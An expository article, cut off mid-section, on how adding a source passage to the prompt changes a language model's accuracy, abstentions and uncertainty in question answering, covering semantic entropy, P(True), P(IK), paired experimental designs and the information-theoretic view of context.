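# How Supplying the Source Passage Changes a Language Model's Uncertainty and Errors in Question Answering

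## Answering from memory and answering from a passage

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. One of its most common uses is answering questions. If a user sends only the question, the model has to rely on what training stored in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that make up the network. The user can also send a text with the question and ask for an answer based on that text.

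*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) pairs the question "When was the last time anyone was on the moon?" with a sentence from a web page: "No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972." Given only the question, a model may well reply "December 1972". It may also say that it doesn't know, or give the wrong but plausible answer "July 1969", the date of the first landing. When the prompt (the text the model receives) includes the sentence, the model only has to find the date and copy it.

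Answering from memory is called closed-book answering. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) gave it that name, by analogy with a student who takes an exam without notes. When a model answers from a passage, the passage is the text supplied with the question, which many papers call the context.

### From probabilities to an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole answer s, given a prompt x, is the product of the steps, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, take as their starting point:

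p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Suppose that, given only the question, the model assigns "December" a probability of 0.7 and then "1972" a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. With the passage in the prompt, the two probabilities might rise to 0.98 and 0.99, which would raise the answer's probability to about 0.97. Adding the passage changes the input x but not the model's weights.

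The answer also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the answer can differ from run to run. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much it varies. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses both methods, generating one greedy answer to each question and then ten sampled answers at T = 1 to see how much they vary. That variation depends on the temperature as well as the model, so a comparison of answers with and without a passage has to keep the temperature fixed.

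Some of the variation between answers is only in wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It's Paris", which are the same answer with a total probability of 0.9. Measures such as semantic entropy therefore group answers by meaning before calculating uncertainty.

Between reading the prompt and producing probabilities, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. Kossen and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any of its answer, and found that a simple linear classifier could use it to predict with good accuracy whether the sampled answers would vary widely. This method requires access to the network, but people who use a commercial model over the internet often receive only the text.

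### What the weights hold and what the prompt adds

A model's parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in its weights. It is patchy, in good part because some facts appear in training more often than others. Gu and colleagues tested this with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining text is public, so they could count the documents that actually answered each question. In all but the smallest models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty such documents as on questions with one to five.

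One of the larger models, with 2.2 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of real Google queries closed-book and 50% when the prompt included a 200-word excerpt containing the answer. Its training text had contained the answer to every question, so at least at this size, a model often can't produce facts that were in its training text.

A model given a passage answers from both the passage and its parametric knowledge. Even with the right passage in the prompt, the nanochat models did better on questions whose answers had also appeared in training. The output alone doesn't show how much of an answer came from each.

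Models that are better at answering from memory are not always better at answering from a passage. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on closed-book questions and 36% on answering from a supplied document, while the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 16% and 58%. The document test requires long written responses, so the difference between a model's two scores isn't meaningful. But the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests, so someone choosing a model for one kind of work would learn little from its score on the other.

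In many experiments, researchers supply a passage that they know contains the answer, which Roberts and colleagues call the oracle context. Outside the laboratory, a search system usually has to find the passage. Answering from a retrieved passage is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, after *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In the simple version that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes, an off-the-shelf search tool fetches text from Wikipedia, and the software combines it with the question before the model answers.

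A search tool returns text that resembles the question but may not answer it. When Gu and colleagues built their dataset, the answer string appeared somewhere in the top hundred documents for 73.9% of the Google queries. The figure fell to 66.2% after a second model checked whether the surrounding text answered the question. For example, one document matched a question about who had won the previous year's women's college basketball championship (South Carolina), but it was about another team's loss to South Carolina. A result from an experiment with guaranteed passages therefore describes what happens after a search has succeeded, which a working RAG system can't guarantee.

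### Correct, wrong and abstained

A reply to a factual question can be correct or wrong, or the model can abstain, which means that it declines to answer. Leaving out the third outcome makes comparisons misleading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions closed-book, and its developer then adds an instruction to answer only when sure:

| Invented tally | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
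| Before the instruction | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| After the instruction | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Accuracy is 40% both times. Wrong answers have fallen by nearly two thirds, and the model knows nothing that it didn't know before.

Real models differ in this way. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes testing models without web browsing on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Two OpenAI models have almost the same accuracy on these questions but very different error rates. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini was correct on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was correct on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama was wrong on 30% of questions and Gemma on almost 59%.

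Published error rates can be compared directly only if they are percentages of the same thing. The OpenAI figures are percentages of all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a percentage of all the questions the model did not get right. By that measure, the invented model's rate falls from 92% to 33%. In the paper's results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both have 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates are 64% and 81%, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per hundred questions. Different models also lead on the two measures in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

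When given the source passage, a model may correctly answer a question it would otherwise have got wrong, or it may decline to answer. Both outcomes reduce errors, so readers can't tell from the drop in errors alone which has happened.

Measured accuracy depends on the grader, and graders make mistakes. Roberts and colleagues manually checked 150 closed-book answers that string matching had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. In one case, the reference answer was "kate mulgrew" and the model had given the actress's full name. The researchers suspect that the problem is milder for systems that take their answers from a text, which are more likely to use the expected wording. If so, string matching exaggerates the benefit of a passage.

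### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence. Uncertainty, U(x), is how widely the possible answers to a prompt are spread, so each prompt has one value. Confidence, C(x, s), belongs to a particular answer s. Suppose ten samples on the moon question give "December 1972" six times, "July 1969" three times and "1975" once. The prompt has a single uncertainty, but if we score confidence by share of samples, the three answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lin and colleagues found that confidence was the better guide to whether a given answer was correct, which makes sense because good and bad answers to the same prompt share the same uncertainty.

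*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that much of the literature uses "uncertainty" and "lack of confidence" more or less interchangeably, so readers can't tell from a number's label which of the two it measures.

Neither uncertainty nor confidence measures correctness. If all ten samples had come back "July 1969", the measured uncertainty would be zero and the confidence would be 1, but the answer would still be wrong. Uncertainty can also be above zero when every sampled answer is correct. Lin and colleagues point out that, as of 2023, the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl in either 2017 or 2018, depending on whether one goes by the season or the date of the game.

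### Wrong answers that vary and wrong answers that repeat

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call a fluent answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change it. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names G12D. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different birthdays for an OpenAI researcher, all wrong.

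A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked the same question. Farquhar and colleagues treat these errors separately because they have a different cause, such as a common misconception in the training text, and because methods that look for variation between answers can't detect them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the greedy answer with fifteen more sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and counts an error as consistent only if all sixteen answers mean the same thing. This definition is strict, since a single differing sample makes an error inconsistent, and a higher temperature would presumably reclassify quite a few. It is still useful for tracking how errors change across models. Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while consistent errors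 held steady or rose slightly.

Step-by-step reasoning, which most leading models now do before they answer, seems to have the same effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincided. With reasoning on, the rate rose in all ten comparisons, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The problems came from mathematics contests and multiple-choice exams, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large for plain factual recall. If it carries over at all, agreement between samples is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it used to be.

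### True to the world and true to the passage

When the prompt includes a passage, an answer can contradict the passage or the facts. In May 2024 a search engine returned an answer recommending glue in pizza sauce. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, point out that the answer was faithful to the page the system had retrieved, which was a joke in a forum thread. Similarly, if the moon sentence misprinted the year as 1973, the answer "December 1973" would match the passage but be factually wrong, while "December 1972" would be correct but contradict the passage.

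The word "hallucination" covers both failures, which causes a lot of confusion. Kossen and colleagues note that it first meant content unfaithful to a source text, mostly in summaries, and later came to mean made-up facts in general. A tool that detects one kind may be useless for the other. For each question, Pham and Tran's benchmark distinguishes the model's closed-book answer, the answer in the supplied facts, and the true answer. Always trusting memory over the supplied facts would not solve the problem, because their larger model answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly when closed-book.

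In the invented example, the closed-book confidence of 0.63 reflected how firmly training had tied a date to the question. With the passage in the prompt, the confidence of 0.97 largely reflects the presence of a suitable date in the text, and a misprinted date might score about as high. Some evidence suggests that these two kinds of confidence are separable. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained to retain very few facts. One of them scored 3.9% on a closed-book test where its ordinary counterpart scored 34.7%. Yet when one such model answered from a passage, its confidence tracked correctness somewhat better than an ordinary model's did. This calibration result comes from a single pair of models, so it is suggestive at most, but it fits the worry that high confidence may show only that the model has found an answer in the passage, not that the answer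 is true.

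## How to compare a model's uncertainty with and without the passage

In the basic experiment, a researcher asks a model the same questions with and without the passage, measures its uncertainty each time and checks which answers were correct. Making sure that only the passage changes is harder, and requires the researcher to make several decisions before the first run, starting with how to measure uncertainty.

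### Choosing a measure

Researchers mostly use six measures, and the access that a model's provider allows often narrows the choice.

| Measure | What it needs | Rough cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Token probabilities | Nothing beyond the answer itself |
| Agreement among samples | Repeated samples, text only | Five to ten answers, plus comparing them |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples; token probabilities are optional | About ten times the computing of one answer |
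| P(True) | The probability of one token; graded examples help | One extra short prompt, more if it lists other samples |
| P(IK) | Access to the network, and graded training questions | Costly training, then a single reading of the prompt |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra tokens |

Token likelihood is the probability of the answer, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. It requires no extra computation, but it falls as answers get longer. Two tokens at 0.95 each give 0.90, and ten give 0.60. A model that copies a whole phrase from a passage can therefore look less certain than one that gives only a year from memory. The usual correction, length normalisation, averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so the two-token and ten-token answers both score 0.95. Farquhar and colleagues use it because it helped in their early experiments,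 though they concede that it has little theoretical backing. Kuhn and colleagues add that longer answers sometimes really are less certain, for instance when the expected answer is a short phrase, which weakens the case for normalising in those instances. Asking for short answers both with and without the passage avoids most of the problem.

The likelihood of a model's answer can also change because the answer itself changes. If a model answers "July 1969" with probability 0.5 without the passage and "December 1972" with probability 0.97 with it, the two probabilities belong to different answers. Some systems let a researcher score a fixed answer by adding "December 1972" to both prompts and reading off its probability in each. Comparing these probabilities shows how much the passage raised the probability of that answer. This comparison is worth reporting alongside the model's confidence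 in the answer it gave.

When the provider returns only text, a researcher can sample several answers and see how well they agree. Lin and colleagues score the similarity of every pair of answers and combine the scores into an uncertainty for the prompt or a confidence for one answer. The similarity score that takes the least compute, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of words that two answers share by the number of different words in both together. "December 1972" and "It was December 1972" score 2/4, or 0.5. Jaccard similarity ignores meaning, so "It was 1972" and "It was not 1972" score 0.75 even though they contradict each other. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a similar module, which estimates how common each word of an answer is across the samples and counts near-synonyms together.

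A better similarity score comes from an entailment model, a fairly small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. A researcher can use it to group answers that mean the same thing and then count the groups. The count is crude, since ten answers split nine to one and ten split five to five both give two groups. Lin and colleagues also propose a continuous version of the count, calculated from the similarity scores between all pairs of answers, because some answers overlap only in part. For example, a model asked which city had Zeus as its patron god might say "Olympia" in one sample and "Greece" in another.

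*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures P(True) with a prompt that repeats the question, gives a proposed answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. Without worked examples, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%, but adding twenty examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, listing five of the model's own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

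P(True) is harder to use with passages. Each worked example needs its own passage to match the passage condition, and Farquhar and colleagues already had to drop some examples when long questions no longer fitted into the prompt. The researcher must also decide whether the grading prompt includes the passage. If it does, the model can check the answer against the text, and a high P(True) may mean only that the two agree. Otherwise, the model has to judge from memory an answer it took from the passage. These are different quantities, so a result labelled "P(True) with the passage" should state whether the grading prompt included the passage.

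P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", estimates how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, without judging a particular answer. To train it, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added an output to the network and retrained the whole model to predict these labels. Farquhar and colleagues use a lighter version that fits a simple classifier to the model's hidden states without retraining the model. Both methods need questions with known answers, and the predictions may not carry over to other material. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on story completion, it was low for almost every item.

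This is a particular worry here because a prompt with a passage looks quite unlike the bare questions P(IK) is usually trained on. The same worry applies to the hidden-state classifiers of Kossen and colleagues, though these have the practical advantage that nobody has to grade answers, because the training labels come from the model's own samples.

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, since the researcher only asks the model for a percentage. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage in steps of ten, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with P(IK). The percentage is generated text, so it can change with the temperature and the wording of the request.

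Semantic entropy is probably the best default for comparing a model's uncertainty with and without the passage. It needs only the model's text output, requires no training, and is calculated the same way in both conditions. Where token probabilities are available, recording likelihood as well takes no extra effort.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

The calculation starts with several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten at a temperature of 1. They also generate one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and use only to judge accuracy. Using a separate answer for accuracy matters because a temperature high enough to show the model's uncertainty also produces more wrong answers.

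The software then groups the answers. The first answer starts a group. The software compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, and adds it to a group if the two answers imply each other. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" makes a claim only as a reply to a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer because the software checks only one member per group.

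The last step is the entropy of the groups. If group i holds nᵢ of the M samples, its share is pᵢ = nᵢ / M, and

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Suppose a small model answers the moon question ten times without the passage:

| Meaning | Samples | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| July 1969 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| April 1972 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1975 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
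| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.280 |

Without the passage, the semantic entropy is 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With the passage in the prompt, nine samples might give December 1972 and one July 1969, for an entropy of 0.095 + 0.230, or 0.33 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely answers, which is 3.6 without the passage and 1.4 with it. With ten samples, the entropy can range from zero, when all the answers agree, to 2.30 nats, when all ten differ.

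This is the discrete version, which only counts samples. The original version adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Anyone who programs the calculation from the published papers should check the denominator. Kossen and colleagues print each group's share as its number of samples divided by K, which in their notation is the number of groups. In the example without the passage, the shares would then be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5. In the example with the passage, they would be 4.5 and 0.5, giving an entropy of −6.42, although this kind of entropy can't be negative. The denominator is surely a misprint for the total number of samples, since the same sentence describes the result as the entropy of a categorical distribution, whose shares must sum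 to one. Farquhar and colleagues use K differently, for the number of samples, in a blog post about their paper.

The worked example in Kuhn and colleagues' paper has a similar problem. It lists an entropy of 0.31 for answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and 0.16 for groups at 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.94 and 0.33 nats. Dividing these values by the number of groups, three and two, produces the printed figures. The team also changed how it estimates entropy from samples between the two papers. According to the blog post, the new method should give the same value on average but worked much better in practice. Entropies from different papers are therefore not safe to compare, and a researcher should recalculate both conditions with the same code.

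Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If a model's true chance of answering "July 1969" is 10%, that answer will be missing from about 35% of sets of ten, and the measured entropy will be zero instead of 0.33. A small difference between the conditions therefore means little for a single question, but the noise mostly averages out over several hundred. The blog post suggests that about five samples are enough, which is reasonable for flagging doubtful answers but makes each estimate even rougher.

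Grouping answers by meaning introduces errors. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their entailment model's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were correct for one set of questions and 95.5% for another. Some mistakes depend on the question. In one case, software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the question asked which of them encephalitis inflames. In another, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the software counted these as two different meanings.

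That last kind of mistake could distort a comparison with and without a passage. Without the passage, a model may give a year in some samples and a full date in others. With it, the model may copy the full date every time. The measured entropy would then fall even if the model was never uncertain about the year. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking some real groupings by hand, which here means checking some from both conditions.

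### Setting up the conditions

Testing a model with no passage and with a passage that contains the answer is enough to measure how much the passage helps, but not to explain why uncertainty fell. The mere presence of extra text might have lowered it, for instance by making the model answer in a more uniform style. Two more conditions on the same questions help separate this effect from the effect of the passage's content.

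One control is an unrelated passage of similar length. An easy way to get one is to shuffle the passages so that each question gets another question's passage, then check that the new passage doesn't contain the answer. If uncertainty falls as much with the unrelated passage as with the right one, the fall isn't due to evidence in the passage.

The other is a false passage, the right passage with a wrong answer written into it. For the moon question, the researcher would change "December 1972" to "December 1973" and leave the rest alone. The replacement has to be the same kind of answer as the original. It also has to appear everywhere the original did, or the passage will contradict itself. In this condition the grader needs one answer key with the true answer and another with the passage's answer, and the results need a separate column for each, because readers couldn't tell which key a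 single column headed "correct" was based on.

Researchers must also choose how much text to supply. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) tested how well five models answered English questions about articles in 18 languages. For 40 of the articles, they compared supplying the whole article with supplying only the paragraphs linked to each question. The models' disadvantage in languages other than English was 0.118 with the whole article and 0.146 with the paragraphs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the amount of text can noticeably change the result, a researcher should choose one length and state it.

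Everything else should stay the same across the four conditions:

- Wording. The prompts should share one template and differ only in the passage. An instruction such as "answer only from the text" makes no sense when there is no text, so a neutral request for a short answer works better.
- Sampling. The temperature, the number of samples, any limits on token choice and the reasoning setting should all match.
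- Answer length. Kossen and colleagues found that asking for a full sentence produced about six times as many tokens as asking for the briefest possible answer.
- Grader. The same method should mark every answer, preferably without seeing which condition it came from. Length and grader tend to change together: Kossen and colleagues marked short answers by word overlap and long ones with GPT-4, so their two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

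It is also safer to ask one question per prompt, because in a closed-book run one question can reveal the answer to another. For example, asking who commanded Apollo 17 in December 1972 could reveal the answer to a question about when someone last walked on the moon, so the prompt would no longer test only the model's memory. To save money, da Silva and Eicher sent each article once with all of its questions, about 41 on average. This is sensible when every condition includes the article.

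Researchers should choose a rule for handling abstentions before the first run, because each rule favours a different result. If a model replies "I don't know" in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero because the replies have the same meaning, just as if the model had given one confident answer ten times. A model that often abstains without the passage could therefore appear to have low closed-book uncertainty, which would make the effect of the passage look small. Dropping the abstentions leaves fewer samples for the calculation. Six abstentions and four different answers would leave only four samples, and ten abstentions would leave none. The cleanest solution is to report the share of abstentions alongside the entropy of the samples that contain an answer. Accuracy results should also list abstentions in a separate column.

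The number of questions should depend on how many errors the researcher expects the model to make with the passage. Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out of their experiments because recent models made too few mistakes to study when given them. At 95% accuracy, 100 questions yield only five wrong answers, too few to test whether a confidence score distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

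### Comparing question by question

Once both runs are complete, the obvious summary is two accuracy figures. A paired table, which follows each question from one condition to the other, contains much more. Here is an invented one for 100 questions without any abstentions, with the mean semantic entropy of each group in nats:

| Without the passage → with it | Questions | Entropy without | Entropy with |
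|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 24 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong → right | 54 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wrong → wrong | 20 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| All | 100 | 1.24 | 0.20 |

Accuracy rises from 26% (24 + 2) to 78% (24 + 54). Kossen and colleagues report the same two percentages for a small Llama 2 model on trivia questions, but they give only the totals, which don't show how many questions the model got right from memory but wrong with the passage. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 22 per 100 questions, and 22 would be most of the 26 it got right from memory.

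The two losses in the invented table are worth checking by hand. The passage may have contained two dates and the model copied the wrong one, or the model may have quoted a longer phrase that the grader didn't recognise as correct. In the second case, the loss is a measurement error and the passage did no harm.

Uncertainty also needs splitting up, because two overall averages can't show whether the model has become more certain of its wrong answers. In the entropy columns, overall entropy falls by more than a nat as accuracy triples, but it falls just as far on the 20 questions the model still gets wrong (from 1.6 to 0.3) as on the 54 that the passage corrected. Without the passage, high entropy marked most of the errors. With it, the wrong answers have almost as little entropy as the right ones, so a user who relied on entropy to catch mistakes would be worse off on those 20 questions.

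Pairing also makes the gain easier to pin down. With b gains, c losses and n questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the invented table, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval for the 52-point gain runs from about 41 to 63. With 22 losses and 74 gains, the change would still be 52 points, but the interval would widen to about 36 to 68. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which fails when several questions share a passage, because one confusing text can affect the answers to all of them. For their main result, da Silva and Eicher therefore calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing whole articles at random, each with all its questions. They also repeated the experiment three times on 40 articles and found gaps between languages of 0.073, 0.079 and 0.070, which gives an idea of how much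 the gap varies by chance with the sample.

### Two designs that measure something else

da Silva and Eicher give the benefit of a passage a name, context gain. For a given model and question it is

context gain = score with the passage − score without it

If the score is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each question in the invented table has a gain of 1, 0 or −1, and the average gain is 0.52. Da Silva and Eicher instead give partial credit for words that the answer shares with a reference answer. They report an average score of 0.285 without the article, and a gain of 0.147 when the models read it in English. For Fon, a West African language, the gain was only 0.006.

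The definition is sound, but the two runs differed in more than the article. da Silva and Eicher report that, with the article, they set the temperature to 0.2 and told the model to use only the text and to indicate when the text didn't support an answer. Without it, they set the temperature to 0 and asked for the model's best judgement from prior knowledge. The small change in temperature probably matters little. The prompts are a bigger problem, because the one used with the article discourages guessing while the other invites it. A guess can earn partial credit by sharing a few words with the reference answer, but a reply that the text doesn't support an answer will usually earn nothing. The true benefit of the articles may therefore be larger than 0.147, but measuring how much larger would require rerunning the experiment with matching prompts.

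This problem does not affect the comparison between languages. The closed-book run has no article, so the gains for English and Fon are calculated from the same closed-book scores, which cancel when one gain is subtracted from the other. The difference of 0.141 is therefore the difference between the scores with the English and the Fon articles. For the same reason, the closed-book run adds no evidence that models read Fon badly. That evidence comes from the main experiment, which kept the questions and prompts the same and changed only the language of the article.

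The closed-book test was also small, with 143 usable answers from four of the five models to 36 questions from six articles. Da Silva and Eicher call it exploratory and give no confidence intervals, so 0.147 is best read as a rough indication that the articles helped.

The problem in *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) is that the two groups it compares contain different questions. The benchmark has 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each written from a fact with a known source. A panel of three language models tried every question without its fact. The 1,601 questions the panel could solve became the "closed-book" group, and the other 1,665 became the "contextual" or "source-grounded" group. Khudov then tested sixteen model configurations, which scored on average 32.6 percentage points higher on the closed-book group.

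The experiment does not show that models do far better from memory than with a source, though a reader who sees only the labels could conclude that. Each configuration answered all the questions in a single run, so no question appears under two conditions. The gap between the closed-book and contextual groups mainly shows that questions three strong models can answer from memory are easier for other models too. Nearly all of the easiest questions (680 of 693) are in the closed-book group, and most of the hardest (885 of 1,001) are in the contextual group.

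Khudov addresses part of this objection by comparing the groups within each level of difficulty. The gap almost disappears among the easiest questions, where the contextual group has only 13 questions, but it stays between 25 and 32 points at the other three levels. Differences in labelled difficulty therefore don't explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't show that the source causes it either, because the two groups still contain different questions. The sorting also depends heavily on who does it. On a sample of 50 questions, the panel judged about 83% to be answerable without the source, compared with about 12% for a human reviewer.

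Khudov released every question with its supporting fact, so the data for a proper comparison already exist. Running the same models on all 3,266 questions with and without the fact in the prompt would give a context gain for each question. The gain should be largest in the contextual group, where the source supplies the most information that the models lack.

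## What changes when the passage contains the answer

Supplying a passage that contains the answer usually raises accuracy. Its effect on uncertainty is harder to predict because the passage may confirm or contradict the answer the model would have given without it. In information theory, extra information reduces uncertainty on average, but a single passage can still increase it. The result also rests on an assumption that language models don't have to satisfy.

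### Uncertainty falls on average, but not for every passage

The theory treats the answer, A, and the passage, C, as random quantities with a joint distribution, which is one consistent set of probabilities for every combination of the two. H(A) is the entropy of the answer without a passage. H(A | C) is the entropy that remains with a passage, averaged over all the passages that might have come up. The difference between them is the mutual information of answer and passage:

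H(A) − H(A | C) = I(A; C) ≥ 0

The mutual information is zero if the passages don't affect the answer, and it equals H(A) if every passage determines the answer. It can't be negative, because in a joint distribution the answer probabilities without a passage are the weighted average of the probabilities with each passage, and averaging spreads probabilities out. For example, if half the passages make 1972 certain and the other half make 1969 certain, the average gives each year a probability of one half.

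Suppose a model gives "December 1972" a probability of 0.9 on the moon question and "July 1969" a probability of 0.1. Four in five of the passages it might receive state the date clearly. The fifth jumbles the first landing with the last one and leaves the model evenly split. In nats:

| Invented example | Share of passages | P(December 1972) | Entropy | Fall in entropy | Shift in the distribution |
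|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | – | 0.9 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Clear passage | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| Confusing passage | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.368 | 0.511 |
| Average over passages | – | 0.9 | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.186 |

The confusing passage more than doubles the entropy, but the average entropy still falls by 0.186 nats, which is the mutual information. A rise in entropy can also accompany better answers. If a model gives 90% probability to the wrong date, "July 1969", and a passage moves it to an even split between that and the correct date, its entropy rises but it answers correctly more often.

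The table's last column gives the persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024). This score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the answer probabilities with a passage and those without. It is never negative. The confusing passage has the higher persuasion score because it moved the probabilities further, even though it made the model less certain. The fall in entropy and the persuasion score can therefore differ greatly for a single passage, although their averages over passages are always equal. Du and colleagues call that average the susceptibility score, which measures how easily passages in general can sway the model on a given question.

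They calculated both scores for six small models from the Pythia family, using short made-up statements as passages. In every model, statements that mentioned the person or place in the question were more persuasive than those that didn't for at least 95% of the open-ended question types. In the one model they studied closely, susceptibility was lower for people and places that the training text probably mentioned often. This fits the theory if the model is already fairly certain about them, because its entropy then can't fall as far.

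Neither score shows whether a model has moved towards the right answer. If a passage turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy doesn't change. The persuasion score is high, at 1.76 nats, but it would be the same if a false passage caused that shift. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) instead choose a target distribution and measure how much closer the passage brings the model to it. For a source passage, the natural target puts all the probability on the answer in the text.

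Someone deciding whether to supply passages at all needs to know their average effect, while someone examining a particular answer needs to know the effect of the one passage supplied. *A Note About Negative Information* (2021), following the statistician Dennis Lindley, draws a similar distinction between the information gained from one experimental result and the average over all possible results, and recommends the average for planning research. An experiment that supplies only passages containing the answer leaves out many of the confusing ones, so the fall in uncertainty it measures will probably be larger than the average over everything a search tool might return.

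### Two prompts don't have to share one joint distribution

The theorem applies only when the probabilities without a passage are the weighted average of those with one. Du and colleagues meet this condition by averaging the model's answers over 600 passages instead of using its answer to the bare question. Most experiments, including the comparison in the previous section, use the answer to the bare question, so their probabilities without a passage may not equal that average.

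For a language model, a prompt that opens with the question is a different text from one that opens with a passage, not the same prompt with the passage unknown. Training may also have led the model to respond differently to the two, such as by guessing when there is no passage and quoting when there is one. If a model gives "July 1969" a probability of 0.9 on the bare question but never more than 0.6 with any passage, relevant or not, no weighted average of its probabilities across passages can equal 0.9.

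*CONTESTS* (2024), a framework for testing this kind of consistency, gives a smaller example, in which a sentence has two words, each either y or n. A model might estimate that the second word is y with probability 0.9, and that the first is y with probability 0.9 when the second is. These estimates imply that both words are y with probability 0.81. The same model might also estimate that the first word is y with probability 0.1, and that the second is y with probability 0.1 when the first is, which imply that both are y with probability 0.01. Each estimate is possible on its own, but no joint distribution is consistent with all four.

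Current models still have this problem to some degree. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records, such as several reports on a claim along with each source's track record. In separate calls, the models estimated the probability that the claim was true, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of the claim if that source was careful or careless. The law of total probability ties these together:

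P(true) = P(careful) × P(true | careful) + P(careless) × P(true | careless)

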